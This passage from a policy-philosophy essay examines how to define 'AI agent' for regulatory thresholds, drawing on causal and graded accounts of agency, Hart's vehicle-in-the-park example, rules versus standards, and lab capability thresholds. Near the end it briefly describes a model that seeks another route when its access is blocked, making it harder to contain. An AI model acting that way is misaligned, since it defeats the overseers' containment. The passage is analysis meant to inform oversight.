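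Under this criterion, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the trained system generally does not, because its policy is frozen.

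The web-searching chatbot also has frozen weights, but it can respond to new information in its prompt. If a tester makes the search engine list the least relevant pages first and tells the chatbot, it may well start reading from the bottom of the list, but it could still fail to adapt to a change it had to discover for itself. The chatbot is still a borderline case because the informal definition does not specify how many changes a system must adapt to, or how much help it can have in noticing them.

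The result also depends on how an investigator models the system. For example, the paper describes a learning program with an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. A detailed causal diagram of this program has two agents, while a coarser but equally accurate diagram has a single agent. The experiments have definite results once the investigator has chosen the variables, so agency is not just a matter of taste on this account. But a regulator could not list the agents from the experiments alone.

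*Agency from a causal perspective* lists eight dimensions of agency, including degrees of freedom, influence and adaptation. It describes content recommenders and GPS navigation systems as "somewhat goal-directed", so even a causal approach can treat agency as a matter of degree.

### Agency as several graded dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree, profiling systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). In both accounts, the one strict requirement is that an agent must have goals. In Dung's example, a robot that selects its movements at random needs no help to move or affect its surroundings, but it isn't an agent because it isn't trying to achieve anything.

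This requirement is very easy to meet. Bacteria meet it because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli, though a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. Dung thinks that sufficiently complex language models have a minimal goal, since the best way to predict their behavior is to attribute to them the goal of predicting text accurately. Without additions such as tools, however, they lack autonomy and efficacy, because they wait for a prompt and only produce text. On this account, the web-searching chatbot is an agent in a weak sense, and its profile is more informative than the label "agent". The account does set a lower boundary, but that boundary is of little use to a legislature because even bacteria pass it.

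Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) disagree with all of this. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, they argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they operate within pre-programmed objectives. The disagreement may arise partly because the two sides use different concepts of agency. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and sees a tension between this usage and the philosophical one. If Formosa and colleagues are right, even the overnight coding assistant is not an agent. But it could still delete a company's database, so the company would need the same safeguards.

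### Core, penumbra and the vehicle in the park

Lawyers have long had to apply words with unclear boundaries. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is unclear. Hart calls the clear cases the *core* of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its *penumbra*. A judge cannot settle a penumbral case by deduction, because the facts do not come already classified, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". The decision can still be rational if the judge has good reasons for it.

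If a law required companies to monitor their "AI agents", it would clearly cover a coding assistant that works overnight, but a judge would have to decide whether it covered a chatbot that searches the web.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than Hart supposed. He imagined a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule ought to exclude it without considering the rule's purpose (Schauer 2008). An AI agent that can act only inside a sealed simulation raises a similar problem. It may be an agent by anyone's definition, yet there is little reason for a rule against damage to outside computers to cover it. So even if everyone agreed on which systems were agents, legislators would still have to decide which of them to regulate.

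### Vague laws and precise ones

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that courts often cannot decide cases by giving effect to the law's requirements, because those requirements are indeterminate. He also argues that courts cannot always decide like cases alike. He does not conclude that the rule of law is unattainable, because he thinks judges have an independent duty to resolve disputes that the law leaves open.

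He has since argued that vagueness is sometimes valuable. Precise laws can be arbitrary, while vague ones can leave the details to courts and encourage people to avoid creating risks. If the law limits an agent to 100 unapproved actions, a developer might build one that stops at 99, however dangerous those actions are. A duty to supervise agents "adequately" would give the developer more reason to think about what could go wrong. This argument is weak where courts aren't competent to judge adequacy, and a judge may know much less about the system than its developer does.

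Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content adjudicators set afterwards. The choice between them depends largely on cost. Suppose a good cut-off costs €2 million to research and each case then costs €10,000 to decide, compared with €110,000 under a standard. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 20 cases. An authority that examines five frontier models a year, and expects any cut-off to be out of date in two years, would apply the rule to only ten cases, so it should prefer the standard. The rule is the better choice for an authority that deals with thousands of businesses that install agents.

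*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how precise a rule is from whether it is fixed in advance. The EU's compute presumption is simple and fixed in advance. Regulators could also fix a complicated rule in advance, with separate conditions for compute, access to tools and hours of unsupervised work. That rule would probably catch fewer harmless models and miss fewer dangerous ones than the compute presumption, but it would take more work to write and check.

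### Whether a threshold needs a fact about agency

The case for setting thresholds without first deciding what agency is can be put as an argument:

1. A threshold for a precautionary duty is justified if it has better consequences than the available alternatives, including having no threshold.
2. Those consequences depend on how much harm the systems would do, how much of it the duty prevents, what the duty costs, and how people respond to it.
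3. All of these can favour a particular threshold even if no fact makes the systems just above it agents and those just below it not.
4. Therefore, a threshold can be justified even if there is no such fact.

A calculation supports the third premise. Suppose a system's expected harm is €10 a year for each action it takes between approvals, and that monitoring costs €1,000 a year and prevents half the harm. Monitoring a system that takes *n* actions between approvals then prevents €5 × *n* of harm a year, which exceeds the cost when *n* is above 200. That justifies a cut-off of 200, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether a system is an agent.

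Harm can depend on how adaptable a system is without there being a sharp boundary between agents and everything else. Agents may be dangerous because they adapt when something blocks their way. If so, harm might rise steeply once systems start to do this, and the best cut-off would be near that point. The steep rise in harm would justify that cut-off, whether or not "agent" was the right word for the systems above it.

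The first premise covers only precautionary duties, so the argument would not justify a law that protected AI systems for their own sake or held them responsible for what they did. Dung suggests that agency may help explain whether a non-human being has moral status. If it does, a legislature could treat some systems unjustly by denying them protection because a simpler cut-off was cheaper to administer.

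### The objection that the line is arbitrary

With a cut-off of 200, the owner of a system that takes 201 actions pays €1,000 for monitoring and the owner of one that takes 199 pays nothing, though the risks differ by only €20 a year. This seems unfair, and the first owner could reasonably ask what is special about 200.

A cut-off of 180 actions would be only slightly worse than the chosen one, since monitoring at that level would cost €1,000 and save €900. There are good reasons to set a cut-off somewhere in this region, but they barely favour one number over the next, so the exact choice is arbitrary. Without a number, though, nobody would know in advance who had to monitor.

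A vague standard would not necessarily be fairer. If courts cannot always decide like cases alike, as Endicott argues, the owners of two similar systems might still get different results, and they would find out only after acting. Legislators can reduce the unfairness by increasing the duty in steps, such as requiring record-keeping from 100 actions and full monitoring from 300. This creates more thresholds, but crossing each one changes an owner's duties less.

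The objection is much stronger against a threshold that bears little relation to the harm, such as one a developer raises only because its next model is about to cross it.

### The objection that vagueness returns

The wording that replaces a vague term is often vague too. The European Commission explains autonomy as "some reasonable degree" of independence, and Anthropic's research threshold refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Someone unsure where autonomy begins may be just as unsure which degrees of independence are reasonable or which accelerations are dramatic.

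*Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* partly defends the word "reasonable". It distinguishes the indeterminacy of such value predicates from true vagueness, and suggests that they may guide people in a way that better respects their intelligence. For instance, a duty to take reasonable care requires a developer to think about what care the situation calls for. The drawback is that officials who enforce the law may reach a different conclusion.

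This defence does not work well for the Commission's phrase, "some reasonable degree of independence". A developer can interpret "reasonable care" by asking what a careful person would do. But the Commission's phrase describes a property of a product rather than conduct, and the Commission does not specify what the degree has to be reasonable for, so a provider cannot work out from the phrase whether its program is covered.

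"Dramatic" is an ordinary vague word, and Anthropic improved on it by requiring progress to be at least twice as fast. The condition still contains terms such as "likely" and "plausible", but the change removes many possible disputes, since a 20 per cent acceleration clearly falls short. Better measurements could also help to distinguish a 1.9-fold acceleration from a 2.1-fold one, but they could not settle whether a 1.9-fold acceleration was "dramatic".

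No series of definitions will remove every borderline case. A new term is worth adopting if it leaves fewer or less important cases in dispute and the rule specifies who decides the rest. Hart's rule against vehicles in a park can work without a complete theory of vehicles because someone has the authority to decide whether roller skates count.

### The objection that agency has no single order

A cut-off on overall agency would require ranking systems from less to more agentic, and graded accounts do not provide such a ranking. For Dung, one system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule ranks only three of the six pairs among the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo's car is above AlphaGo. The rule cannot rank Waymo's car against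 Claude, for example, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality.

Adding up the levels would produce a complete ranking, but the order would depend on the weights, so it wouldn't establish which system is more of an agent. With equal weights, Waymo's car scores 14 and Claude 13. If generality counts three times as much as each of the other dimensions, Claude scores 19 and the car 18.

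But a rule only has to separate the systems it covers from those it doesn't, which doesn't require a complete ranking. It could apply to every system that reaches level 3 for both autonomy and efficacy. That would cover Claude and Waymo's car but not AlphaGo, which has level 1 for efficacy, or ChatGPT-3.5, which has level 2 for both. The rule is also consistent with Dung's partial order, because if it covers one system, it also covers any other that is at least equal to it on every dimension.

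Different duties can also depend on different dimensions of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that autonomy should determine how closely people monitor a system, and efficacy what safety measures it needs. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to verify that a system is pursuing the right goals, and generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough. Regulators using this approach would have more boundaries to draw and defend, but they would also have to explain which danger each duty addresses, which a single score for agency would hide.

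### Replacing agency with capability

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly avoided these problems by replacing their broad autonomy thresholds with thresholds for particular abilities, such as automating AI research. A system that runs a business by itself for months could remain below the research thresholds if it knew nothing about AI research. The newer thresholds therefore help determine which systems need particular precautions, without settling which systems are agents.

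This is an improvement for most safety rules, because the harm was the reason for asking about agency. Dung warns that an account of agency that departs too far from the ordinary concept might fail to explain what people wanted the concept to explain, such as the difference between merely behaving and being an agent. That criticism would be fair if a developer presented its research threshold as a theory of agency, but it doesn't apply to a developer that uses the threshold to decide when to improve its security.

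The question of which systems are agents still partly matters for loss of control, however. Two models might be equally good at writing code that breaks into computers, but only one might look for another route when someone blocks its access. That model would be much harder to contain, and a test of coding ability would not distinguish it from the other. Anthropic's sabotage threshold partly accounts for this difference because it still refers to a capacity for goal-directed operation.

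Kenton and colleagues' criterion could be the basis for a more direct test. In a sealed environment, testers could change which actions lead to a reward, let the model learn about the change, and measure how often it switches to actions that still earn the reward. A developer could set a threshold for that rate without settling whether the model is an agent.
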